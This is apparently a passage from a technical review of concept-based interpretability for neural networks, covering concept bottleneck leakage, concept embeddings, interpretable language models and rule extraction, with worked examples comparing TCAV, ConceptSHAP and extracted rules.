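A concept value is a number such as 0.7 or 0.9, so it can encode more than whether the concept is present or absent. Leakage is information about the label that the concept values contain beyond what the named concepts mean.

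Suppose arthritis is severe exactly when a knee has both bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Half of all knees have spurs, half have narrowing, and the two are independent. The bottleneck contains only one concept, spurs. With the true spur values, no classifier can be more than 75% accurate, because a knee with spurs is as likely to be severe as not. A jointly trained network can get around this by outputting:

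- 0.1 for knees without spurs;
- 0.7 for knees with spurs but no narrowing;
- 0.9 for knees with both.

If values above 0.5 count as "present", the concept prediction is always correct. If *g* predicts "severe" for values above 0.8, the label is always correct too, because the spur value also encodes narrowing. Suppose a doctor looks at a knee with the value 0.7, confirms that it has spurs and sets the value to 1. This changes the model's prediction from the correct label to "severe".

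*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that improved its predictions of "male" in photographs of people by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Such leakage is easy to overlook because it does not make the predictions worse.

### Evidence that bottlenecks leak

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. A predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The joint model's good accuracy in Koh and colleagues' tests is therefore weak evidence that its predictions rely on the ten concepts.

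Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for individual concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both independent and joint models. This evidence is less convincing, because the maps are unreliable and because all birds of a species share the same concept values in this dataset, so a model can infer a bird's wing pattern from its head.

They suggested that independent training might be the only method that works as intended. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the predicted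 concept probabilities told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first network was trained without any information about the odd-or-even task. The probability it gives depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it carries information about the image even when the answer is always "not 4". Here the values for "is a 4" closely followed the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

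In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent concepts and a label that was positive when at least two of them were present. They put only two of the concepts in the bottleneck. A predictor given the true values of those two ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model did so 99.9% of the time.

### Measuring leakage

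Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a leakage score for each concept:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In the knee example, the true spur values provide 38% of the information needed to determine severity and the leaky values provide all of it, so the score is 0.62. A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another.

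Leakage can occur even when a model's accuracy is perfect. On artificial images of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained one joint model with λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, the first model's label accuracy stayed at 100%, while the second's fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between the leakage score and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

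Leakage was higher when λ was low, when concepts were missing, and when *g* was too simple for the task. Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum for *g* when the task needed a more complex function increased it in seven of nine, so making *g* easy to interpret can make the concepts less trustworthy.

### Attempts to stop it

In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and values above about 10 began to interfere with learning the label.

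Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck to represent the missing concept. The unit did not reliably learn that concept, and it sometimes carried information about the named ones. They also tried removing correlations between the concept representations. This failed too, partly because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

A stricter solution is to train the two parts independently and round every predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to *g*. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in such models. In the knee example, though, rounding would bring accuracy back down to 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues add that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can carry a good deal of information about the input.

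*Chat-CBM* (2025) uses a language model, without further training, to predict the label from the concepts. On one dataset, ordinary bottleneck models were accurate but did not respond properly to interventions, which the paper attributes to leakage. Chat-CBM responded properly and was more accurate than models with rounded concept values.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled concepts contain no information about the image or its label, so a model that is still accurate must be using other information. The paper's model, which represents how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one.

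A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the label. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model called ECBM scored 0.002, compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, because ECBM predicts the label from the image instead. The comparison used a single training run for each model.

### Whether all leakage is bad

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept set is incomplete, as it usually is in practice. The concepts then lack some of the information needed to predict the label, so a model has to get it elsewhere or lose accuracy. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes.

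To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the label error after all the concepts are set to their true values. With 22 of the bird concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent model without leakage. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model and became more accurate as concepts were corrected.

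For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different starting points. Without the extra term, they shared 2.0. This shows that the leaky model gives the named concepts sensible weights, but the comparison leaves out most of the final layer. Five hundred smaller weights can together outweigh the five largest, and something in the unlabelled units accounts for a difference of 26 percentage points.

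Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain an incomplete task either. The second point is only partly right, because the independent model leaves much of the task unsolved but bases its predictions on the named concepts. Parisini and colleagues take the opposite position for high-risk uses. They advise first training several classifiers on the true concept values. If none is accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for this approach.

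*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) looks for contradictions between known concepts to identify a missing one. For example, someone who knows only a traveller's distances to the North and South Poles expects one to rise as the other falls. If the traveller descends below the Earth's surface, both distances can fall, which reveals that depth is missing from the list of concepts. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to search for hidden directions that correspond to such missing concepts, and weighs them by their effect on the prediction. In simulations, it distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, where depth causes no such contradiction.

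### Doing without concept labels

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, and many datasets have no concept labels at all. Koh and colleagues point out that this can be worthwhile where new examples are harder to obtain than extra labels, as in medicine. Other researchers have tried to avoid the expense of labelling.

A post-hoc bottleneck keeps a trained network and measures its activations along concept directions. A new final layer then predicts the label from these measurements. The directions can be CAVs, which need far fewer labelled images than a full bottleneck, or they can come from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) notes that using CLIP removes the need for concept labels but restricts the user to CLIP's image encoder. Post-hoc bottlenecks also inherit the weaknesses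 of CAVs, and random directions can give almost the same accuracy as concept directions. Some versions recover lost accuracy by adding a connection that bypasses the concepts, which gives up the bottleneck.

A label-free bottleneck also automates the choice of concepts. A language model lists properties that might distinguish the classes, and a model such as CLIP estimates how strongly each image shows them. Nobody has checked these values against the images, so the user has no assurance that they measure the concepts they are named after. Espinosa Zarlenga observes that such models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. In the tests of *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the label-free model leaked strongly because its final layer used the exact concept values to predict the class.

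### Concept embeddings

A concept embedding model represents each concept with vectors instead of one number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, describe how it works. For each image and concept, the network computes a vector c⁺ for the concept being present, a vector c⁻ for its being absent, and a probability *p* that it is present. The final layer receives the mixture

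ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

Suppose that for one bird and the concept "black wings", c⁺ is (2, 1), c⁻ is (0, 1) and *p* is 0.8. The mixture is then (1.6, 1). If a person corrects the concept to "absent", *p* becomes 0 and the mixture becomes (0, 1), with the second number unchanged. Because the network computes new vectors for every image, it could use that second number to encode the colour of the beak, and correcting "black wings" would not remove that information.

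This makes the models accurate even when concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues report from earlier work that removing up to 90% of the concepts on the bird dataset left accuracy essentially unchanged, which they take as a sign that the models depend heavily on leakage. Raising λ didn't help, because the vectors then carried more information about other concepts.

Concept embedding models often respond well to interventions if they are trained with random corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also train the model to select the next concept to be corrected, and they penalise errors more heavily if they remain after several corrections. Their model outperformed earlier ones when it received corrections. However, Parisini and colleagues found that this kind of training can put extra information about the label into whichever vector matches the true concept. A correction that selects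 this vector then gives the model that extra information as well as the fact that the wings are black. Good intervention results are therefore weaker evidence of clean concepts in these models than in Koh and colleagues' models.

### Bottlenecks for language models

Sun and colleagues turn existing language models into text classifiers with a concept bottleneck. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a smaller model scores every text by its similarity to each concept. The bottleneck learns to reproduce these scores, and a weighted sum of its outputs predicts the class. On film reviews, the classifier was 90.1% accurate, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

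A correction step raised the accuracy to 94.1%. It sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. A favourable review that complains about the script would get a zero for "weak script". Sun and colleagues describe this as removing errors, but the step also adds information about the class label to the concept scores, so part of the gain may come from leakage that the method introduces.

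In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a text-generating model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first that can trace any output to its input context, understandable concepts and training data. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it has more than 33,000 named concepts, and an automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the output, the model splits its activation *h* into three parts:

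h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The output layer is linear, so the logit for each token is exactly the sum of three contributions. An analyst can see how much each concept added, and can strengthen or suppress a concept as the model generates text. To limit leakage, the developers sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the annotator's labels during training. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Among smaller models, the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with scale.

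Steerling-8B has no real bottleneck, because the remainder contains whatever the other two parts leave out. The three parts always add up to the original activation, so nothing is blocked. Training discourages the model from relying on the remainder, but the unnamed concepts far outnumber the named ones. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts, but they count both kinds together, so even a perfect score would not show how much of the text the named concepts explain.

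## Extracting rules that are written in concepts (CME and logic-based models)

ECLAIRE and similar methods produce unreadable rules for photographs because the conditions refer to pixels. Concepts have readable names, but importance scores don't show how the concepts combine. Suppose a network's answer depends on two independent concepts, each present half the time. The network might require both, at least one, or exactly one. If the two concepts together are complete, ConceptSHAP gives each a value of 0.5 in all three cases. A rule such as IF stripes AND NOT spots THEN zebra has readable conditions and shows how they combine.

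### CME: a concept predictor followed by a tree

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, approximate a trained network with two simpler parts:

f(x) ≈ q(p(x)),

where *p* turns the input into concept values and *q* turns those values into a label. CME stands for concept-based model extraction.

To build *p*, the analyst labels the concepts in some of the training images and runs the images through the network. CME trains a separate predictor for each concept on each layer's activations. It then keeps the most accurate predictor for each concept, so one concept may be predicted from an early layer and another from a late one. A concept can have several values, such as square, ellipse and heart, whereas TCAV would need a separate CAV for each value.

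To build *q*, CME runs *p* on all the training images and fits a decision tree or a logistic regression (which turns weighted sums into class probabilities) to the resulting concept values. It trains *q* to predict the network's own output, not the true label. If *q* is a tree, each path from root to leaf is an IF-THEN rule written in concepts.

Kazhdan and colleagues first tested CME on dSprites, a collection of artificial images in which a white figure varies in shape, size, rotation and position. One network classified the images by shape, and another distinguished all 18 combinations of three shapes and six sizes. Both classified every test image correctly. Given concept labels for 100 images, CME predicted the concepts relevant to each task accurately and the others poorly, as one would expect if the networks had discarded information irrelevant to their tasks.

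The extracted models agreed with the two networks on 100% and 99.3% of test images. Net2Vec, an older method that extracts concepts from a single convolutional layer, reached only 24.5% and 38.3%. This comparison is weak evidence about the methods in general. On the easier task, Net2Vec did worse than guessing among the three shapes, which would give about 33%. It also had no access to the later, fully connected layers, where the shapes form clearly separate clusters. CME's perfect score on the easier task is unsurprising because the concept "shape" is the label itself, and the layers near the output have to contain it.

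The bird dataset from the previous section was a harder test. The network, an Inception-v3, was 82.7% accurate. Kazhdan and colleagues used concept labels for 15 images per species, or 3,000 images in total, about half of the training set. They compared CME with Net2Vec and with a sequential bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues had trained.

| Model | Concept F1 score | Fidelity to the network | Accuracy |
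|---|---|---|---|
| CME | 86.3% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Net2Vec | 85.9% | 73.8% | 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 92.0% | 77.5% | 75.7% |

The bottleneck model agreed with the network more often than CME did, although it had learned from the true species labels rather than the network's outputs. Two models can evidently agree because both are often right, even if neither describes the other.

Average concept scores also don't show how errors are spread across images. If shape and size are each predicted correctly 90% of the time but are never both wrong in the same image, 20% of images have an error. Kazhdan and colleagues therefore counted errors per image and found that CME got at least four of the 112 bird concepts wrong in 25% of the test images.

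They conclude that the network must rely on information beyond the named concepts. This is plausible, since the network was more accurate than the bottleneck model. But the low fidelity could also come from the predictors, if the network encodes some concepts in a form that logistic regression can't extract.

According to the paper's abstract, Kazhdan and colleagues used CME to show how to improve accuracy by over 14% using only 30% of the concepts. To get this figure, they replaced the predicted values of the 32 most important concepts with the true values, in both the training and the test images, and retrained the logistic regression. Its accuracy then exceeded 96%. They did not train a better network, and the accuracy of the original network remained 82.7%.

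The bottleneck model improved in the same way. Kazhdan and colleagues take this as a sign that a network can't learn these concepts from the training images. A simpler possible explanation is that the true concept values describe the species rather than the individual photograph, as in Koh and colleagues' tests, so 32 of them are almost enough to identify the species.

### From a truth table to a formula

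*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes a family of networks that take concept values between 0 and 1 and return both a class and a logical formula. They can explain their own predictions or those of another classifier. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents a network of this kind that keeps the formulas short.

A formula with 100 concepts would help nobody, so training has to discourage the network from using most of them. For each class, the method adds up the absolute weights leaving concept *j* to get a total γⱼ, and converts the totals into shares:

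αⱼ = exp(γⱼ / τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ / τ).

The setting τ controls how strongly the shares favour the largest totals. Training then minimises

label error + λ · H(α), where H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ,

with one entropy term *H* for each class. Entropy is highest when all concepts have equal shares and zero when a single concept has everything. The penalty therefore favours using few concepts, while the label error rises if the network drops one that it needs. The network also multiplies each concept value by its share divided by the largest share, so a concept with a small share has little effect on the layers above.

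For example, a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. The network receives three concepts, which are top switch up, bottom switch up and daylight. If training ends with totals of 3, 3 and 0.5, and τ is 1, the shares are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. Their entropy is 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal shares. Dividing by the largest share gives 1, 1 and 0.08. The method drops concepts below 0.5, so it removes daylight and keeps the two switch concepts.

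It then runs the examples through the network and rounds the concept values and outputs to 0 or 1:

| Top switch up | Bottom switch up | Network's output | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Each row with an output of 1 becomes a rule whose conditions are joined by AND. Joining the rules with OR gives the formula for the class:

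lamp on ⇔ (NOT top AND bottom) OR (top AND NOT bottom).

With real data, the method starts with the rules that cover the most examples and adds others only if they make the formula more accurate on separate data.

The table contains only combinations that occur in the data. If no example had both switches up, the formula would give "off" for that case, whatever the network does. Rounding also loses information. In the previous section's leakage example, the spur values 0.7 and 0.9 led to different diagnoses, but both round to 1. No formula based on the rounded spur values could match the network on all knees, so low fidelity would be a sign that the original values carry extra information.

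Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The table compares it with a decision tree, whose depth they limited to keep its rules fairly short.

| Task | Accuracy, entropy network | Accuracy, tree | Fidelity of formula | Terms, formula | Terms, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| Electoral democracies | 94.5% | 85.6% | 90.9% | 3.1 | 30.2 |
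| Odd and even digits | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Bird species | 93.0% | 81.6% | 99.9% | 3.7 | 45.9 |

The entropy network was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network on all four tasks, and three of the formulas are very short. The digit formula has 50 terms, apparently because each of its five rules includes one digit and excludes the other nine. On the intensive care task, the formula's prediction differs from the network's for about one patient in five.

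The 99.9% fidelity for birds is less impressive if each species counts as a separate yes-or-no question. With 200 species, a formula that always answered "no" would then agree with the network about 99.5% of the time. The formulas' average F1 score, which compares them with the true species, was 95.2%. Bayesian rule lists, an older method that learns rules directly from the concepts, scored slightly higher on this measure in all four tasks. But their rules were longer, and learning them took about three days for the birds, compared with three minutes for the entropy network.

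The formulas also changed when Barbiero and colleagues retrained the network on different parts of the data. The bird formulas scored 36% for consistency and the intensive-care formulas 29%, where 100% means that the same concepts always reappear. Each formula may accurately describe its own network, but with this much variation it is risky to read any one of them as the definition of a species or the cause of a death.

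### Rules over discovered concepts

CME and the entropy network need named concepts. TreeICE, from *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, uses the concepts that ICE finds through non-negative matrix factorisation. It averages the amount of each concept over the positions in an image and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's label from these averages. One of its rules for bird photographs is, in effect, IF concept 2 AND concept 8 THEN olive-sided flycatcher. Readers have to work out what each concept is from five example images.

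The experimenters varied the number of species from 4 to 14 and the number of concepts from 5 to 30. On average, the tree agreed with the network on 78.7% of images, compared with 88.9% for ICE's linear approximation. With only five concepts, the tree did better than the linear approximation, whose agreement with the network sometimes fell to 20% or less.

People found the tree easier to use, though. In a study with 70 participants, each person saw one type of explanation and predicted which of four species the network would choose for each of six photographs. Those with the tree were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for those with the linear explanation, and they were more confident. The tree scored significantly higher on satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not on trust.

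The network's last layer computes a weighted sum. ICE's linear version uses that layer's weights, but the tree replaces the sum with a series of thresholds that the network doesn't contain. This substitution probably explains the difference in fidelity, and it is part of the reason the tree is clearer.

Formulas can replace the tree. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) clusters the activations of a network that classifies tissue samples, then uses a logic explained network to produce formulas describing which clusters are present or absent in a sample.

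NeSyFOLD uses the filters of an image classifier as conditions in its rules. A filter is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the program names a filter by taking the images that activate it most strongly, marking the relevant areas and comparing them with hand-drawn outlines of objects. The filter gets the name of the object whose outline overlaps most with the marked areas. Even the greatest overlap can be small, so a readable rule may contain a misleading name.

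### Deep concept reasoning: a new rule for each input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which uses the concept embeddings from the previous section to generate a separate rule for every input. For each class, one small network uses a concept's vector to determine whether the concept is relevant, and another determines whether the rule should contain the concept or its negation. DCR then evaluates the rule using only each concept's degree of truth, a number between 0 and 1.

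Suppose a fruit is soft to degree 1, round to degree 0.1 and yellow to degree 0.8. The small networks mark "soft" as irrelevant and negate "round", which gives the rule IF NOT round AND yellow THEN banana. "NOT round" has a truth value of 0.9, and AND takes the lower of the two values, so the score for "banana" is 0.8.

In one test, DCR had to predict the sum of two handwritten digits without labels for the individual digits. It was 97.4% accurate, while four systems that were given the rules of addition reached between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR's own rules were correct, such as one that gave a sum of 17 when one digit was a 9 and the other an 8.

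Anyone can check how DCR evaluates a rule, but the small networks hide how the rule was chosen. The vectors may contain more than the concepts, so DCR could in principle recognise the banana first and then write any rule that happens to be true of it. Results on photographs of celebrities strengthen this concern. When the concepts in the test differed from those in training, readable models that used only degrees of truth performed close to chance, but DCR still did well. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in the vectors.

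They also join the individual rules with OR to get a formula for a whole class, but acknowledge that the formula may not match the model's exact reasoning. *CLMN* (2025) applies similar rules to language models and warns that predicting from the rules alone, without the text's full feature vectors, would work badly. A rule can explain only part of a prediction that also uses those vectors.

### Learning the logic along with the network

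*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) inserts a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the classes of a bottleneck model. Each gate receives two concepts, and training selects one of 16 operations for it, such as AND, XOR or IMPLIES. Gradient-based training requires smooth versions of these operations. For XOR, the gate computes a + b − 2ab, so the concept values 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.74. A weighted sum of the gates' outputs then determines the class.

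The model identified 81.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 75.2% for a plain bottleneck model, and it recovered the correct formula on artificial XOR data. But two other findings make its rules for birds less convincing. Randomly paired concepts worked as well as learned pairs, so a different random draw could give different rules with similar accuracy. And when Vemuri and colleagues trained the logic layer on the true concept values, it reached only 64%, less than the full model reached with predicted concepts. Noisy concept labels may be part of the reason, but leakage would produce the same pattern.

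To reduce leakage, *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rounds every concept to 0 or 1 before it enters layers of AND and OR operations. Each rule that applies to an image adds its weights to the class scores. The model distinguished malignant from benign skin conditions with 76.0% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary bottleneck model. On a second collection of skin images that none of the models had trained on, it was 73.5% accurate, and the next best method was 64.3% accurate.

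A bottleneck model with rounded concepts but no logical layers reached only 63.8%, so rounding alone doesn't explain this result. The advantage in F1 score was smaller, at 63.4% against 59.7% for the next best method, so accuracy may exaggerate the improvement. The rules link ulcers, crusts and visible small blood vessels to malignancy, which agrees with medical knowledge.

*NEUROLOGIC* extracts rules from an already trained transformer that classifies the sentiment of texts. The conditions in these rules come from hidden activations, so they still have to be interpreted in words.

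### Same answers, different computation

A network for the staircase lamp could check the two cases in the formula separately, or it could count the raised switches and test whether the total is one. The formula would have perfect fidelity either way, but it describes only the first calculation.

Some networks are designed to avoid this gap. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), if the weights satisfy certain conditions, every unit computes a logical operation and the extracted formula matches the network exactly. Otherwise, the method measures how far the formula departs from the network. Even an exact formula doesn't show whether its inputs represent the concepts they are named after.

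A model trained without concept labels can predict every training label correctly and still learn the wrong concepts and the wrong rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The model can learn to represent each digit only as 0 for even or 1 for odd, and then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct labels for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, which is wrong. In the paper's experiments, common remedies often failed to prevent such shortcuts.

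Even when the concepts are labelled, the concept predictor's errors pass into the rule. If a rule has four conditions and the predictor is right about each 97% of the time, with independent errors, all four are right only 89% of the time. Barbiero and colleagues found that some of DCR's wrong answers came from wrong concept values that led to wrong rules. A rule fitted to predicted concepts, as in CME, can also fit the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor mistakes shadows for black wings, the rule IF black wings THEN crow may match the network because both respond to shadows.

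If fidelity is to show that a rule has captured something specific to the network, the rule should at least agree with the network more often than an independently trained model of similar accuracy does. CME did not meet this standard on the bird dataset.

What an intervention shows depends on where the analyst makes the change. Kazhdan and colleagues changed concept values in the extracted model, which shows how that model uses them but not how the original network does. In a model that predicts through its rules, such as Gao and colleagues', changing a concept value tests the model itself. To test a rule about an existing network, the analyst has to change the input or the network's activations and compare the new output with what the rule predicts. With dSprites, one could change the shape and the position separately and check whether only the shape change alters the label. This would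 show which concepts the network depends on, but not the steps between them.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes changes of this kind to explain image classifiers. It adds up the contributions of the units just before the last layer, largest first, until the total gives the network's original answer. A typical image needed one unit in a ResNet-50 and three in a vision transformer, an attention-based image classifier. It turns each selected unit into a condition with a threshold, then blurs parts of the image until the unit no longer meets the condition, to identify a region that the unit depends on.

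Their results also show why a rule based only on which units are active could mislead. For one class, a unit was active in 78.1% of the images but was selected in only 10.0%. In a study with 465 people, the explanations helped participants predict a network's answers significantly better than ACE and CRAFT did on two of three tasks. The link from the unit to the answer comes from the network's weights, and the blurring tests the link from the image to the unit, but a person still has to name what the region shows.

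## How the methods agree and differ

The methods differ in what they require from the analyst and in whether they change the network. The table compares them, and its last column gives one favourable result for each method from the work that introduced it.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | Is the network changed? | Internal structure exposed | Output | Supporting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
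| TCAV (Kim and colleagues) | Examples of a named concept, random examples, inputs from one class | No | A direction in one layer | A score from 0 to 1 for each concept, class and layer | Scores roughly followed the use of picture or caption in four networks |
| ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues) | Images of one class | No | Clusters of activations | Ranked groups of image segments | Removing the top five concepts caused errors on over 80% of images |
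| Completeness and ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | Labelled inputs and the number of concepts | No, but a small extra network maps scores back to activations | A set of directions | One score for the set and a share for each concept | Found the five relevant shapes among 15 |
| Conceptual Explanation (Küsters and colleagues) | Features of the signal and a way to change them | No | None | The effect of each feature on the prediction | Identified causes of correct predictions on three datasets |
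| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | Concept labels for all training examples | Yes, a new model | A layer with one named unit per concept | Concept values and a prediction | Correcting two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 |
| ECLAIRE (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues) | Training inputs | No | Temporary rules about hidden units | IF-THEN rules about input features | Fidelity between 55.7% and 94.7% on six tasks |
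| CME (Kazhdan and colleagues) | Concept labels for some inputs | No | Probes on several layers | Concept values, and rules if the second part is a tree | Fidelity of 74.4% on birds |
| Entropy network (Barbiero and colleagues) | Concept values and class labels | Yes, a new model | Weights that select concepts | One logical formula per class | Fidelity between 79.1% and 99.9% on four tasks |

### Where the concepts enter the prediction

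If a network is written as *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)), most of the methods differ in what the upper part *g* receives. In TCAV, *g* receives the ordinary activation. The classifier that defines the concept takes the same activation as input, but nothing it computes affects the prediction. In ICE and similar methods, *g* receives an activation rebuilt from the concept values. The concept contributions therefore describe the prediction made from the rebuilt activation, which, as Kůr and colleagues point out, may differ from the network's own. In a bottleneck model, *g* receives only the concept values. Rule extraction replaces the network with rules, and Küsters and colleagues' method does not split the network into *h* and *g*.

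The main doubt about TCAV is that a direction it finds may represent stripes very well and still play no part in the prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, a unit certainly plays a part if *g* gives it any weight, and the main doubt is whether it represents the concept it is named after.

The word "bottleneck" also covers more than one design. Kůr and colleagues use it only for models in which every value that *g* receives lies between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues' most accurate bird model passes on logits, which can fall outside that range, so by that definition it belongs with the concept embedding models, even though it has only one number per concept.

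### A majority vote among three concepts

Suppose a layer has three entries, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, each of which is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The concepts are independent, and each is present half the time. The logit is

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 1.5,

and the network answers "yes" when the logit is positive, which requires at least two concepts. Four of the eight equally likely combinations meet this condition. Assume that the network's answers are always correct.

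The gradient is (1, 1, 1) for every input, and a clean CAV for the first concept is (1, 0, 0). Their dot product is 1, so the sensitivity is positive for every input in the class and the TCAV score is 1. The other two concepts also score 1. If ACE found a cluster for each concept, it would rank all three equally, because it ranks concepts by their TCAV scores.

Suppose an analyst knows only whether the first concept is present. If it is, the answer is "yes" in three cases out of four, and if it is absent, the answer is "no" in three out of four, so the best guess is right 75% of the time. Guessing without any concepts is right 50% of the time, so completeness is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Adding a second concept leaves completeness at 0.5. When both are present or both absent, the answer is certain, but when they differ it depends on the third, so the best guess is still right 75% of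 the time on average. Knowing all three concepts gives a completeness of 1.

A concept adds 0.5 if it comes first, nothing if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes third. Its ConceptSHAP value is the average, 1/3.

An analyst who tests the network without looking inside it, as Küsters and colleagues do, would change one concept in the input and run the network again. The network's answer would change only when the other two concepts differ from each other, which happens half the time.

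Rule extraction with these concepts as conditions could return the rule "IF at least two concepts are present THEN yes", which agrees with the network on every input. If the layer belongs to a bottleneck model, an analyst can also correct its values. For example, the values (1, 0, 0) give a logit of −0.5 and the answer "no". If the analyst sees that the second concept is present and changes the values to (1, 1, 0), the logit rises to 0.5 and the answer becomes "yes".

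All these results are correct, but they aren't equally informative. Suppose the logit were 3z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.1z₃ − 1.5, so that the first concept alone determined the answer. All three TCAV scores would still be 1, because each concept raises the logit. The ConceptSHAP values, however, would change to 1, 0 and 0. Flipping the second or third concept would never change the answer, and the rule would shrink to "IF the first concept is present THEN yes".

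### Leaving out a concept

Now suppose the analyst of the majority network never thinks of the third concept.

| Result | All three concepts | Third concept left out |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score of each concept | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness of the set | 1 | 0.5 |
| ConceptSHAP value of each concept | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Flipping a concept changes the answer | half the time | half the time |
| Fidelity of the best rule | 100% | 75% |

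The TCAV scores don't show that a concept is missing. The test from outside doesn't show this either, unless the analyst notices that inputs with the same two concept values get different answers. Completeness and fidelity both reveal that a concept is missing, but they don't identify it.

The choice of rule also becomes arbitrary. Four rules each agree with the network on exactly 75% of inputs: IF both concepts are present, IF either is present, IF the first is present, and IF the second is present. A tree-learning program would return one of them, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the network needs both concepts or that one is enough. This may partly explain why extracted formulas change so much when researchers retrain a model on different data.

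In a bottleneck model with only two units, accuracy should fall to 75%. This drop would alert the analyst, but with joint training, leakage can prevent it.

### Adding a concept the network ignores

Completeness and fidelity can also mislead, since both can be perfect for an explanation that uses a concept the network ignores. Suppose the layer has a fourth entry that always equals the first but has zero weight in the logit. An analyst who uses the fourth concept in place of the first still gets a completeness of 1, a ConceptSHAP value of 1/3 for each concept and a rule with perfect fidelity.

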